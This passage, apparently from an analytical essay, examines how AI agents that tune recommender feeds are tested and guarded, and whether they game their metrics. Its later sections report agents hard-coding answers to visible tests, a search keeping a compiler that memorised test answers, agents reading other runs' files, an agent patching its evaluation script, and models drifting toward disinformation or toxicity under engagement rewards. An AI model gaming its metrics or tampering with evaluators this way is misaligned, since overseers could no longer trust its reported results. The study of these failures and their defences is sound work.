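A platform could instead rank a random half of its creators by the new rules, but it would then have to merge two rankings into one feed. *Producer-Side Experiments Based on Counterfactual Interleaving Designs for Online Recommender Systems* (2023) examines this difficulty. The creators also compete for the same places in the feed. Mummalaneni and colleagues point out that boosting everyone's tweets equally would leave their order unchanged, so the effect of boosting some users does not show the effect of boosting all of them.

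A more thorough solution is to divide both creators and users into groups, so that users on the new ranking see only posts by creators on the new ranking. Everyone who sees those creators' posts is then on the new ranking, and a long enough test could capture how the creators adapt. *Estimating Treatment Effects under Algorithmic Interference* (2024) uses such a design as a benchmark for creator experiments, but calls it too resource-intensive to use for every change.

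The split also makes each market smaller, so users have fewer posts to choose from. *The Price of Isolation* (2026) finds that the resulting distortion is modest for the feed as a whole but about ten times larger for content the system is still exploring. For that content, the distortion can be as large as the effects such experiments typically try to measure.

Platforms can also assign whole clusters of users or whole countries, as in several of the designs that *Reducing Symbiosis Bias Through Better A/B Tests of Recommendation Algorithms* (2023) cites. This keeps more creators together with their audience, but it leaves few units to compare. Suppose a metric's change over the test varies between countries with a standard deviation of 1 per cent. With ten countries in each group, the confidence interval would be

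±1.96 × √(1²/10 + 1²/10) = ±0.88 percentage points

YouTube's agents produced site-wide gains of less than 0.1 per cent, which such a test would have almost no chance of detecting.

A platform can also switch all of its users between the old and new rankings in alternating periods. All creators then face the same rewards at the same time, but holidays and news can distort the comparison, and posts and habits carry over from one period to the next. If creators take three months to adapt, as some of the French outlets seem to have done, switching every week would never show their full response. Switching every six months might, but one comparison would then take a year, and the rest of the feed would have to stay nearly unchanged during that time.

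A holdback doesn't solve the problem either, because users who stay on the old ranking still see posts that creators have adapted to the new one. Their feed may get worse along with everyone else's.

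## Do guardrails stop the drift?

A guardrail, such as a limit on user reports, might prevent harm by blocking a change that increases replies through provocation. The loops at YouTube, Meta and Kuaishou all have guardrails, but how well these protect users depends on how the system enforces them and what they measure.

### Four ways to enforce a limit

Ordinary code can enforce a hard limit before a change goes live, as when the optimiser in Meta's CORAL trims a proposal that exceeds the budget. Such a limit always holds, but it works only for quantities that software can calculate from the settings alone, such as serving cost. That excludes whether users will regret the time they spend on the feed.

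A statistical veto blocks a change if an A/B test shows too large a fall in a guarded metric. Kuaishou's AgentX has such vetoes, with exceptions. A veto can cover anything a company can measure in its users, but the measurements are noisy, so it lets some harmful changes through and blocks some harmless ones.

A penalty subtracts points from the target metric when a change breaks a limit. The optimiser can still break the limit if the gain in the metric is larger than the penalty.

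Human reviewers can catch problems that no metric covers, because they can read the code or look at the posts. But their time is limited, and at YouTube's rate of about a hundred experiments a week, spending half an hour on each would take 50 hours. Reviewers may also care more about the target than about the guardrail. In 2020, according to a colleague's memo, Facebook's chief executive would not launch a remedy for false content if it reduced MSI too much.

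The YouTube agent's own guardrails are instructions in a prompt, so they depend on a language model following them.

### When a guardrail protects the goal

If enforcement is perfect and every metric is free of noise, there is an exact condition for when small changes are safe for the goal.

Write a small change as *d*, a list of adjustments to the feed's settings. The gradient of a metric lists how much the metric rises per unit of each setting, so multiplying the two lists item by item and adding up the results gives the effect of the change. Let *t*, *g*<sub>1</sub>, …, *g*<sub>k</sub> and *u* be the gradients of the target, the guarded metrics and the goal, with every metric scored so that higher is better. The loop accepts any change for which

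*t* · *d* > 0 and *g*<sub>i</sub> · *d* ≥ 0 for every guarded metric

Farkas' lemma, a standard result about linear inequalities, implies that no acceptable change lowers the goal exactly when

*u* = *a* *t* + *b*<sub>1</sub> *g*<sub>1</sub> + … + *b*<sub>k</sub> *g*<sub>k</sub>, with *a* and every *b* at least zero

This assumes that at least one acceptable change exists, and it ignores effects too small to show up in the gradients. If the equation holds, the effect on the goal is a sum of nonnegative terms, so the goal can't fall. The lemma proves the harder half of the result, that if no such weights exist, some acceptable change lowers the goal.

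The invented feed below has two settings, and the numbers give the effect of raising each setting by one step.

| Metric | More posts by friends | More provocation |
|---|---|---|
| Replies (target) | +1 | +2 |
| Freedom from reports | 0 | −1 |
| Session length | +1 | +1 |
| Satisfaction (goal) | +2 | −1 |

If the team guards against reports, the condition holds, because satisfaction = 2 × replies + 5 × freedom from reports in both columns. Any change that raises replies without raising reports therefore makes users more satisfied. If the team guards session length instead, the only weights that fit are −3 for replies and 5 for session length, and the condition fails because the weight for replies is negative. One more step of provocation raises replies by 2 and session length by 1, so it passes the guardrail but lowers satisfaction.

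If each gradient is drawn as an arrow on a sheet of paper, the goal is safe only when its arrow lies in the wedge between the target's arrow and the guardrail's. A second guardrail can widen the wedge but never narrow it, so adding one never makes the goal less safe in this sense.

However, a new setting can make a good guardrail inadequate. Suppose an agent finds a way to favour misleading headlines, and one step of this setting adds 1 to replies, leaves reports unchanged and lowers satisfaction by 1. The weights of 2 and 5 would predict that satisfaction rises by 2. No other weights fit all three settings, so the report guardrail no longer protects the goal. In general, the condition requires the metrics to capture everything about a change that matters to the goal. This is much harder to achieve when an agent can rewrite a model's code than when it adjusts a few allowances.

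A feed that fails the condition won't necessarily get worse, because the lemma describes the worst acceptable change, and an agent that makes training faster has no particular reason to find that change. The danger is greatest where the harm itself raises the target, as when provocative posts draw more replies.

### What happens to whatever the metric leaves out

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) study what happens when an optimiser goes far beyond small changes. In their model, a person cares about several attributes of the world, but the optimiser's metric includes only some of them. Increasing any attribute makes the person better off but uses up limited resources. Each attribute has a minimum level.

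They first prove that if the optimisation converges, every attribute omitted from the objective ends at its minimum. If one were still above its minimum, the optimiser could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to raise an attribute that the objective includes.

Their main theorem is that, for any level of well-being, however low, full optimisation leaves the person at or below that level if the floor of even one omitted attribute is low enough. This holds for any choice of included attributes and any algorithm that eventually pushes the metric as high as it will go. The theorem assumes that, for every level of well-being, the feasible states that reach it form a closed and bounded set. Roughly, this means that changing the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or undesirable.

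Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the model with a recommendation system that has four attributes: advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity and community well-being. Overall value is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. The target includes only the first two. The table adds an invented starting point and a floor of zero for each attribute.

| State of the feed | Revenue | Engagement quality | Diversity | Well-being | Target | Overall value |
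|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Partway | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Fully optimised | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |
| Fully optimised, diversity at least 5 | 6.1 | 6.1 | 5 | 0 | 12.2 | 17.2 |

Optimising the target helps at first, because the feed starts with little revenue or engagement quality. Past the halfway row, further gains in the target make the feed worse overall. A guardrail on diversity makes the final feed better than the starting one, though well-being still falls to zero. A guardrail raises the floor of one attribute, but the theorem's result still holds if a single unguarded attribute has a low enough floor.

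Holding every omitted attribute constant would prevent the harm, since any gain in the target would then raise overall value. But in this example it would also leave the feed at 16, because any improvement has to take resources from diversity or well-being.

Another remedy is to keep revising the metric. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that small improvements in the metric help the person if the metric contains the attributes that currently give the most value per unit of resources and the optimiser wastes no resources. In the example, revenue and engagement quality are the right attributes to include until all four attributes reach 5, after which the team has to stop or change the metric. The remedy works only if the optimiser changes the world slowly enough for people to react. A loop that acts every three days may be too fast when users take months to respond.

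Including an attribute in the metric can also cause trouble. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) analyses a proxy that gives a small reward for an intermediate step towards a goal. The policy with the highest average reward can then stay at that step and never reach the goal. Opening an app is such a step, since people open it to get something else.

The main theorem describes an end point that a real feed may never approach. Many of the YouTube agents' launches raised a metric by about 0.1 per cent, and a better ranking model can improve several attributes at once instead of trading one for another. The theorem is most relevant to a feed that has run out of such improvements.

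### Fifty small losses

Real guardrails also have to work with noisy data. Suppose a change lowers a guarded metric by 0.1 per cent, and the standard error of the A/B test, the typical size of its chance error, is also 0.1 per cent. The team blocks a change only if a one-sided test at the 5 per cent level shows harm. The measured fall must then exceed 1.645 × 0.1 = 0.1645 per cent, and the chance of this is

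Φ(−1.645 + 0.1/0.1) = Φ(−0.645) ≈ 26 per cent

where Φ is the share of a standard normal distribution below a given value. The other 74 per cent of such changes get through, so an agent that proposes 68 of them launches about 50. If their effects compound, the metric falls by

1 − 0.999<sup>50</sup> ≈ 4.9 per cent

At AgentX's rate of ten launches in three weeks, 50 launches would take 15 weeks. The guardrail never measures the total loss, because each test compares a new version with the latest one, which already includes the earlier losses. The example pessimistically assumes that every launch does harm, but a loop that improves its target by worsening a guarded metric could come close to this.

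Adding up the test results would understate the damage. The changes that pass tend to be those whose measured fall is too small by chance, so the average measured fall is 0.056 per cent instead of the true 0.1 per cent, and the 50 results add up to a loss of 2.8 per cent.

#### Requiring evidence of safety

The rule in this example lets a change through unless a test proves harm. A non-inferiority test reverses the burden of proof. The team sets a margin, which is the largest fall it will tolerate, and a change passes only if the test shows that any fall is smaller than that:

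no significant harm: measured effect > −1.645 × standard error

non-inferiority: measured effect > −margin + 1.645 × standard error

With a margin of 0.2 per cent, the chances of passing are as follows.

| True effect | No significant harm | Non-inferiority | No significant harm, 25 times as many users | Non-inferiority, 25 times as many users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95% | 64% | 95% | almost 100% |
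| −0.1% | 74% | 26% | under 0.1% | over 99.9% |
| −0.2% | 36% | 5% | almost 0% | 5% |

In the small test, non-inferiority is much stricter than the ordinary test for harm. In the large test, the ordinary test catches nearly all losses of 0.1 per cent, while non-inferiority allows almost every one because the team has declared such losses tolerable. A loop with plenty of users could therefore pass 50 non-inferiority tests and still lose 4.9 per cent in total.

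Using both tests closes much of this gap. *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics* (Schultzberg, Ankargren and Frånberg, 2024) describes how Spotify does this in its product teams' experiments. In the paper's example, a change must increase the minutes of music played, and a non-inferiority test must show that podcast minutes have not fallen by more than the margin. Further tests check for a significant fall in either metric or a rise in the share of users whose app crashes. A final check confirms that the two groups have the intended sizes, since a mismatch could mean that the experiment is faulty.

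Schultzberg and colleagues also show that adding guardrails makes a good change more likely to fail, though requiring a change to pass every non-inferiority test doesn't increase the risk of launching a harmful one. If a harmless change has an 80 per cent chance of passing each of four independent guardrails, it passes all four only 41 per cent of the time. Raising each chance to 95 per cent would bring the combined chance back above 80 per cent, but would require about 75 per cent more users. A loop that runs many small tests will therefore either reject many good changes or need looser guardrails.

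#### Comparing with the old version

A company can measure the accumulated loss directly with a holdback, a group of users it keeps on the version from before the 50 changes. The guarded metric will be 4.9 per cent lower for everyone else than it would be on the old version. Even a holdback with a hundredth as many users as one test group would measure this difference with a standard error of only about 0.7 per cent, so the loss would be easy to see.

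The company could also limit the total decline, for example by pausing the loop if the holdback shows a guarded metric down by more than 2 per cent. It would then have to find which changes were responsible, because the holdback shows only their combined effect. If a few changes caused most of the decline, the company could narrow the search by switching off half the changes for a new random group, and then half of those that might still be responsible. This would not single out a cause if all 50 changes were equally harmful.

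The holdback has drawbacks as well. Engineers must keep the old version running, and the users who stay on it miss any real improvements. Like the A/B tests, the holdback reveals only losses in things the company measures.

### Sortify: an agent that adjusts its own penalties

*Let the Agent Steer* (Cheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed public account of penalties in a live improvement loop. It describes Sortify, an agent that ranks recommended products for the online marketplace Shopee in two unnamed Southeast Asian countries. Sortify's task is simpler than a feed agent's in one respect, because Shopee can measure sales directly, while a social media company cannot directly measure satisfaction. According to the report, AI agents wrote both the system's code and the report under one engineer's direction.

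Sortify's offline target is the influence of sales value on the ranking. For each pair of products, Sortify calculates how much of the difference in their scores comes from each factor. If sales value puts one product ahead by 3 points and advertising puts the other ahead by 1, sales value has a 75 per cent share of the influence. A higher share means the ranking depends more on sales value, but not necessarily that people will buy more.

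About every four hours, Sortify collects live results and searches through 5,000 combinations of seven ranking weights for the one with the highest score:

score = 10 × relative rise in target − Σ (penalty weight × breach²)

The sum covers limits on the influence of orders and advertising, among other things. With a penalty weight of 15,000, breaking a limit by 1 per cent subtracts 1.5 points, which cancels a 15 per cent rise in the target. Breaking it by 10 per cent subtracts 150. Because the breach is squared, large violations are penalised heavily but tiny ones hardly at all, so the penalty does little to keep the search strictly within a limit.

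The penalty weights change as the loop runs. Code raises a weight by about 28 per cent after a breach and lowers it by about 8 per cent after a round without one. A language model then reviews up to 20 past rounds and can multiply each weight by anything from 0.5 to 2. It can also correct the formula that predicts live results from offline ones, which shifts the limits. One such correction can move a limit by about ten percentage points, which is larger than the example limit Cheng and colleagues give, a 5 per cent fall in the influence of orders.

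The language model must cite past rounds as evidence for each adjustment, and code keeps the penalty weights between 1,000 and 80,000. These rules prevent a single bad answer from removing a penalty, but the range is wide. Without the automatic adjustments, five halvings in a row would take a weight from 30,000 to the minimum in about 20 hours. The penalty for a 1 per cent breach would then be no larger than the reward for a 1 per cent rise in the target. Cheng and colleagues report no such episode, and the model's corrections became fewer and smaller over the main experiment. They do not publish the penalty weights for each round, so readers cannot check whether the limits became stricter or looser.

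#### Results in the first country

The main experiment lasted 25 hours. It started from what Sortify had learned in earlier rounds, and produced these live results compared with the existing ranking:

| Round | Sales value | Orders | Advertising revenue | Advertiser value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −3.6% | 0.0% | +0.7% | +7.9% |
| 3 | −1.5% | +1.7% | −0.8% | −1.0% |
| 4 | +0.2% | +1.7% | −8.7% | −8.1% |
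| 5 | +1.9% | +3.8% | −5.8% | −5.6% |
| 6 | +0.9% | +2.7% | −9.4% | −10.8% |
| 7 | +9.2% | +12.5% | +5.7% | −8.9% |

Between rounds 2 and 7, the gain in the offline target rose from 18.2 to 41.6 per cent, while the live change in sales value ranged from −3.6 to +9.2 per cent. The offline target was therefore a poor guide to the size of the live effect, and in round 2 it improved while sales value fell. The round 7 result is uncertain because it comes from an early-morning period with only about 12,000 impressions. The table has no confidence intervals.

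Advertiser value, a combined measure of what advertisers get for their money, was negative in every round after the second. Cheng and colleagues list no limit that covers it directly. They limit the influence of advertising on the ranking to protect advertising revenue, but revenue still fell by as much as 9.4 per cent. Neither fall proves that the search broke a limit, because the limits apply to offline measures. The theorem on omitted attributes would lead us to expect this pattern, but six short, noisy rounds can't establish the cause.

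The weight given to orders when ranking advertised products swung between 1.96 and 8.91 in two full cycles, the second narrower than the first. A high weight looked good offline but hurt sales of unadvertised products, so the next round's limits pushed the weight back down. Cheng and colleagues conclude that adding penalties to a single target can approximate the conflict between advertising and ordinary sales but not resolve it.

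#### A person picks the version to launch

In the second country, Sortify started without experience. Sales value rose in only 30 per cent of its first 11 rounds and fell by 2.4 per cent on average. The team narrowed the search and ran 12 more rounds, in which unadvertised products usually lost when advertising gained, and vice versa. Only one set of weights raised both sales value and advertising revenue.

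People chose those weights, froze them and tested them for seven days. Sales value per user rose by 4.15 per cent and advertising revenue by 3.58 per cent, and Shopee launched the new ranking. The best of 12 rounds can look better than it really is because of luck, but the seven-day test used new data, so its results are much better evidence than those of the chosen round. The published results leave out advertiser value, but they show that advertisers paid 4.19 per cent more per click. This could mean that the clicks were more valuable or that advertisers got less for their money.

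Sortify can run its four-hour cycle without a person, but Cheng and colleagues deliberately left it to people to decide whether to launch. Poor rounds still reached shoppers in the test group despite the search limits, but the freeze and the longer test kept those rounds from becoming the ranking that everyone saw.

### Stopping while the metric is still useful

One easy way to meet the gradient condition is to guard the goal itself. A feed can probably come closest to this by asking users in every test whether they want to see more posts like the ones they were shown. But even a good survey would often miss small losses. If answers run from −1 to 1 with a standard deviation of 1, a test with 20,000 answers per group has a standard error of 0.01. The ordinary test for harm would then miss a loss equal to one answer in 100 falling by 1 in 74 per cent of cases, the same rate as for the 0.1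 per cent loss in the earlier example.

A team can also avoid over-optimisation by not trying to maximise the target. Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023) tried this in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, where they trained GPT-2, a small language model, to continue everyday conversations. One reward measured how closely the wording of a reply matched a human reply, and another measured whether it had the same intent, such as asking a question. In place of human judgement, they used an average of other measures of text quality and variety.

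When they maximised either reward alone, quality rose and then fell. They call the turning point the "proxy point". They then trained the model to

stay as close as possible to the original model, subject to reward *i* = proxy point *i* for each reward

Training automatically raises the weight on each reward when the reward is below its proxy point and lowers the weight, if necessary below zero, when the reward is above it. An ordinary guardrail, by contrast, limits other metrics while the optimiser keeps pushing the target up.

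The method produced higher quality than ordinary training with fixed weights, and it held up better when training lasted three times as long. Setting the levels 10 per cent too high or too low reduced quality. Finding each proxy point separately also reduced it, because the two rewards affect each other. *The Perfect Blend* similarly argues that a single stopping point for all reward models is impractical because each has its own flaws.

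Letting the model maximise both rewards up to a cap at their proxy points worked less well than having it aim for those points while staying close to the original model. Moskovitz and colleagues think this was because training became less stable. They also point out that the usual way of adjusting the weights guarantees only that the average of all the versions produced during training converges, and a live feed has to run one particular version. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) proposes a method for language models in which the latest version itself converges.

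The experiments covered one small model, one task and two rewards, usually with five runs per method. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, lists bounded rewards and early stopping among the defences against over-optimisation. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) uses the constrained method for comparison, repeating the search for the proxy point several times and taking the most conservative result.

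All these ways of choosing a stopping point need some measure of the true goal. A feed team could test several levels of engagement, survey users at each and aim for the level with the highest satisfaction. The team would have to repeat the surveys as the feed changed, because an agent could later reach the same level of engagement by tempting users instead of interesting them.

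## Do AI agents game the metrics they are given?

An agent told to reach a safe level of engagement might still do so in ways that don't help users. The experiments closest to this case used simulated audiences, the others used coding and research tasks, and none ran on a live feed.

### Posts written for simulated readers

In a small 2024 experiment, Pan and colleagues had a language model revise a social media post over several rounds to get more engagement, and measured how toxic the text became. They were studying a kind of metric gaming called "in-context reward hacking". *COBALT* (2026), a paper on coding models, explains that this gaming needs no retraining, because it comes from the feedback a model receives as it improves its own work. That feedback can also be wrong. When *COBALT* gave models some faulty test cases, even recent models often changed their code to fit the faults.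 The agents at YouTube, Meta and Kuaishou also have imperfect feedback, because they work from noisy records of past results.

*LCO* (2026) reuses the task to test a method for constraining such loops. It measures whether toxicity grows from round to round with Kendall's coefficient, which compares every pair of posts in a series:

κ = (pairs where the later post is more toxic − pairs where it is less toxic) / all pairs

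Five posts with toxicity scores of 2, 3, 4, 3.5 and 6, in that order, form ten pairs. Toxicity rises from the earlier post to the later one in nine pairs and falls in one, so κ is (9 − 1)/10 = 0.8. The coefficient measures the direction of the trend but not its size, so a steady rise from 2.0 to 2.1 would give the maximum value of 1. In *LCO*, the language model GPT-3.5 scores the engagement, so a rising score does not show that people would engage more.

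El and Zou (2025) went further in *Moloch's Bargain* by training the models. They had two small open models, Qwen and Llama, write posts about 1,024 news articles. Another model, GPT-4o-mini, played an audience of 20 people with different biographies, who chose between two posts on each article. Training then made the models more likely to write the kind of post that won. In a second version, the models also learned to predict the audience's comments. The prompts included an instruction to stay truthful.

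El and Zou tested the results on 1,024 new articles and used GPT-4o to judge whether each post contained disinformation. They also repeated the whole experiment with an audience described only by traits such as age, education and income.

| Model and training | Wins against the untrained model | Posts with disinformation | Change in disinformation with the other audience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, untrained | – | 1.66% | – |
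| Qwen, trained on winning posts | 55.4% | 3.97% | −12% |
| Qwen, trained on posts and comments | 57.5% | 4.79% | +77% |
| Llama, untrained | – | 7.78% | – |
| Llama, trained on winning posts | 52.8% | 6.64% | −25% |
| Llama, trained on posts and comments | 52.4% | 5.53% | −3% |

The paper's headline figure, 188.6 per cent more disinformation, comes from Qwen, whose posts containing disinformation rose from about 17 to 49. Llama's posts also won more often after training, but they contained less disinformation. Across both audiences, disinformation rose in three of eight comparisons, so training for approval can make a model less truthful, but usually didn't in this experiment.

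It is also unclear whether the false details helped the posts win. In one of the paper's examples, an article reported at least 78 deaths in a bombing and the trained model wrote 80. That is a serious error in a news post, but it is hard to see why readers would prefer it. Detection errors also matter when rates are this low. If GPT-4o wrongly flagged one honest post in 100, more than half of the untrained Qwen's 1.66 per cent would be false alarms, although a constant error rate could not explain the rise.

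El and Zou checked their simulation against real people only for product descriptions. Participants preferred the trained Llama's version in 56.2 per cent of 925 comparisons, almost the same share as among the simulated customers. El and Zou note that real social media users might recognise and penalise invented facts.

### Two coding agents and a visible score

Many programmers now give a coding agent a dataset, a scoring script and one file to edit, and leave it to keep whatever changes improve the score. Askarbekuly, Al Mdfaa and colleagues (2026), in *Autoresearch with Coding Agents*, ran this kind of loop on a problem from their own app, which helps people memorise the Quran. The agent had to write a program that takes a rough transcript of a recording, identifies the verses and splits the text between them. The program also had to reject recordings that were not recitation. Its score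 was

total error = detection error + splitting error + rejection error

so lower was better, and an empty program scored 2. The researchers compared Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.8, with Codex, running GPT-5.5. Each agent had three runs of at most 30 experiments or one hour.

At first the agents could see all 258 recordings, and the failure reports included the correct answers. Askarbekuly and colleagues measured gaming by counting the verse numbers written directly into each final program. A few can be legitimate, but a long list suggests that the program stores answers to particular recordings instead of working them out. Claude Code's programs contained none, while Codex's contained 39, 19 and 41.

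Codex also scored far better. It finished with an average error of 0.007, while Claude Code stopped after 12 or 13 experiments at 0.078. After 13 experiments, though, Codex was only modestly ahead, at 0.026 to 0.044. Much of its later gain came from special cases for single recordings, which the instructions did not prohibit.

Askarbekuly and colleagues then made four changes and ran everything again. They hid 107 recordings and left 151 visible, removed the correct answers from the failure reports, told both agents about the hidden recordings, and gave each run an isolated copy of the files. They added the isolation because agents in some runs had read other runs' work or left notes for future runs. Codex's programs no longer contained any verse numbers.

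| Average over three runs | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Everything visible: total error | 0.078 | 0.007 |
| Some recordings hidden: total error on visible ones | 0.069 | 0.020 |
| Some recordings hidden: total error on hidden ones | 0.121 | 0.251 |
| The same, without rejection errors | 0.121 | 0.085 |

The last two rows conflict because of a single mistake. Only two hidden recordings were not recitation, so when one Codex program failed to reject one of them, its error rose by 0.5. On the rest of the task, Codex's programs were better and more consistent than Claude Code's, which the researchers had not expected. Codex had pushed its error on the visible recordings far below what it could achieve on new ones, but the extra effort neither improved nor worsened its results on new recordings.

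The experiment covers one task and three runs per agent, so it can't show that either product is generally more prone to gaming. It also can't show which of the four changes stopped the memorising. Hiding recordings and removing the answers probably mattered most, since they leave an agent with little to memorise and no reason to do so. The loop's best program had an error of 0.079 on the hidden recordings and has since replaced the app's hand-built software, which had an error of 0.760 but had not been designed for this score.

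### When the program gets longer

Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, measured the difference between visible and hidden results on 30 larger tasks, from a program that reads a common data format to an entire operating system. They ran Codex, Claude Code and a third agent, OpenCode, about 2,000 times in total. The visible tests check features one at a time, and the hidden tests combine them. For a database, the visible tests might check that it can join two tables and that it can group rows, while a hidden test asks it to group the rows of two joined tables. The measure of gaming is

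gap = share of visible tests passed − share of hidden tests passed

The agents passed nearly all the visible tests, but every model still had a gap, which was smaller for stronger models. The 90th-percentile gap grew by about 27 percentage points with each tenfold increase in the length of the reference program. Length explained only about a fifth of the variation, so some short programs also had large gaps.

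A positive gap is a broad definition of gaming. Zhao and colleagues found that deliberate exploits were rare and that most failures came from features that worked alone but not together. An honest programmer with limited skill would produce the same pattern. They also tested a compiler that Claude had written under continuous human supervision and found a gap of 14.5 points, compared with a median of 55 points for agents working alone on the same task. The supervised compiler accepted many invalid programs because its developers had tested it only on valid ones.

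In one of those runs, Codex had already produced a real compiler that passed 53 per cent of the visible tests and 43 per cent of the hidden ones. The search then discarded this compiler for a later version that stored the answers to the visible tests. That version passed 97 per cent of the visible tests but none of the hidden ones.

Longer searches did not reliably close the gap. In an earlier experiment by the same team, three models spent 100 steps trying to speed up kernels, small programs that each do one calculation on a graphics chip. The team tested each kernel alone and then as part of training a full model. After 10 steps, the share of kernels that ran faster alone was 26.4 percentage points higher than the share that sped up full training. After 100 steps, it was 57.8 points higher. Gains in the isolated test increasingly failed to carry over to full training, though this does not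 mean that the kernels got worse.

How often agents game a metric depends heavily on the task and the definition of gaming. *Reward Hacking Challenges Oversight of Autonomous Research Agents* (Huang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on 38 tasks without asking them to cheat. The models gamed the metric in 30.5 per cent of attempts at open-ended research tasks, but in only 2.9 per cent of attempts at task-specific kernels.

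Memory can lead an agent to keep gaming a metric once it has started. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026), three models each played 20 series of ten Wordle games in an environment with a planted shortcut, and their memory carried over between games. The models often needed several games to find the shortcut, but after using it once they almost always used it again. Two other models never used it. A trial of an improvement loop could therefore end before any gaming begins, and the loop's record of successful changes could later lead it to repeat a change that games the metric.

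### An agent that improves itself

The loops described so far improve a program. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) presents one that improves the agent doing the work. The researchers are from Weco AI, which also produced SpecBench and sells agents of this kind.

Their system has two nested loops. In the inner loop, a research agent works on a task such as training a prediction model. It edits the code, sees a public score and tries again until it has spent a fixed budget. It then submits one solution. In the outer loop, another agent rewrites the research agent's own code, for example its rules for choosing which attempt to build on. The system grades each rewritten agent *a* by

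grade(*a*) = average over tasks of the hidden score of the solution that *a* submits

and keeps a rewrite only if its grade beats the best so far.

The research agent is given only the public score while it works, but the outer loop selects agents by their results on hidden data. Suppose one agent raises its public score to 0.90 by fitting quirks of the visible data, but scores only 0.60 on the hidden data. Another scores 0.80 on the public data and 0.75 on the hidden data. The outer loop would keep the second agent, whereas a loop that selected on the public score would keep the first and build on its methods.

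Over eight days the system tried 99 rewrites and accepted seven, and the best grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778. Srikanth and colleagues then measured gaming on kernels, which were not used in the selection. They tested 38 combinations of a kernel and a model to train, averaging three runs for each. A kernel counted as gaming if it was more than 2 per cent faster when run alone but either crashed in training or lost more than half of that speedup.

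| Research agent | Rate of gaming | Combinations out of 38 |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 55% | 21 |
| After 47 rewrites | 39% | 15 |
| After 85 rewrites | 32% | 12 |
| Designed by people | 39% | 15 |

The fall from 55 to 32 per cent is encouraging because nobody had instructed the loop to reduce gaming. But it is based on only 38 combinations, and if these are treated as independent, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the fall runs from about 2 to 45 percentage points. The final agent's advantage over the human-designed one is only three combinations, which could easily be chance.

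The definition may also count honest work as gaming. Suppose a kernel takes up 5 per cent of the training time and an agent makes it twice as fast. The kernel's speed rises by 100 per cent, but overall training speed rises by less than 3 per cent. If "half of the speedup" means half of the percentage gain, this optimisation counts as gaming even though the agent did what it should.

Srikanth and colleagues did not run a version of the loop that selected on public scores, so they cannot show that the hidden grades caused the fall in gaming. The final agent's prompts also contain a new sentence telling the model that hidden data will determine its score and that it should prefer robust solutions. That sentence alone might have reduced gaming. The outer loop may have found it because of the hidden grades, in which case both explanations are partly right.

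### How much carries over to feeds

An agent should find it harder to game a live feed's metric with memorised answers. An A/B test measures people who have not yet reacted to the new version, so the agent has no answers to copy, and it cannot write their replies for them. Live tests are also slower and scarcer than runs of a scoring script, so an agent can try fewer ways of gaming the metric. The rates of gaming in coding experiments are therefore poor estimates of the rate for feed agents.

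Testing on new users protects against a program that fits old data too closely, but not against a bad metric. If provocative posts draw more replies from last month's users, they will probably draw more from this month's users as well. SpecBench's hidden tests are useful because they measure the goal more closely than the visible tests do. Running an A/B test on new users doesn't make replies a better measure of satisfaction.

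*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes a chatbot whose answers were optimised partly for "Love" reactions from users. In the past, warm goodbyes had often received these reactions. The share of answers containing "bye" rose from 0.72 per cent to 2.0 per cent with a moderate weight on the reactions and 2.8 per cent with a high one. With the high weight, the model sometimes repeated "bye" over and over. Although the reactions came from real people, training reinforced a phrase that was associated with them. Lowering the weight limited the problem. This was ordinary model training rather than an agent's improvement loop, though feeds rank posts by similar predictions of what users will do.

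An agent gains more room for gaming when it influences its own yardstick. YouTube limits this influence by scoring its agent's new rewards on a separate offline metric. If the agent could also choose that metric, chance alone would help it. Suppose a useless change has a 5 per cent chance of looking like a real gain on any one metric. With 20 independent metrics to choose from, the chance of at least one false gain is

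1 − 0.95<sup>20</sup> ≈ 64 per cent

A later A/B test would expose most of these false gains, provided that the agent did not also choose which live metric counts.

An agent that can edit production code might tamper with its evaluator, because that code also determines what the company records as a view or a session. No feed company has reported such a case, but Weco's self-improving agent did edit an evaluation. One task's hidden scoring script crashed whenever a single test failed, and the agent added a patch to prevent this. Srikanth and colleagues describe the patch as a proper repair that made the score more accurate, but the same access would have let the agent make the score less accurate.

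Feed agents mostly make smaller changes than the coding agents in SpecBench, which build whole programs. A typical proposal at YouTube edits about ten lines. SpecBench's results suggest that larger programs offer more opportunities for gaming, so a ten-line edit should offer fewer. But a one-line change to the weight that a feed's ranking gives to replies can fill the feed with arguments, and hidden tests of code quality would not detect the problem.

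### Keeping part of the evaluation sealed

The main remedy in these experiments is to judge the agent on something it cannot optimise directly, such as held-out data, which it does not work on. In a sealed evaluation, the agent also can't read the data, edit the scoring code or receive detailed feedback on its failures.

The alternatives have had mixed results. Zhao and colleagues gave agents more visible tests, including tests that combine features. The gap fell from 35 to 9 points on one database task but grew by 25 points on the C compiler. More tests help when an agent could have done the work but had no reason to, and they help much less when the work is too hard for it.

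In their earlier experiment, the researchers also asked the agents to review their own progress for signs of gaming. When the agents did this after every improvement in the score, gaming fell from 78.5 to 59.1 per cent on kernels but rose from 44.1 to 64.8 per cent on problems in areas such as scheduling and packing. Reviews at random steps reduced gaming on kernels at one frequency, but not at slightly higher or lower ones. A company would therefore have little reason to expect a consistent benefit from asking its feed agent to check itself for gaming.

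Hidden tests work better when their results decide which version to keep. In the compiler example, selecting on hidden tests would have kept the version that passed 43 per cent of them. If people check the hidden tests only afterwards, they can discover the bad choice, but the search will already have built on it.

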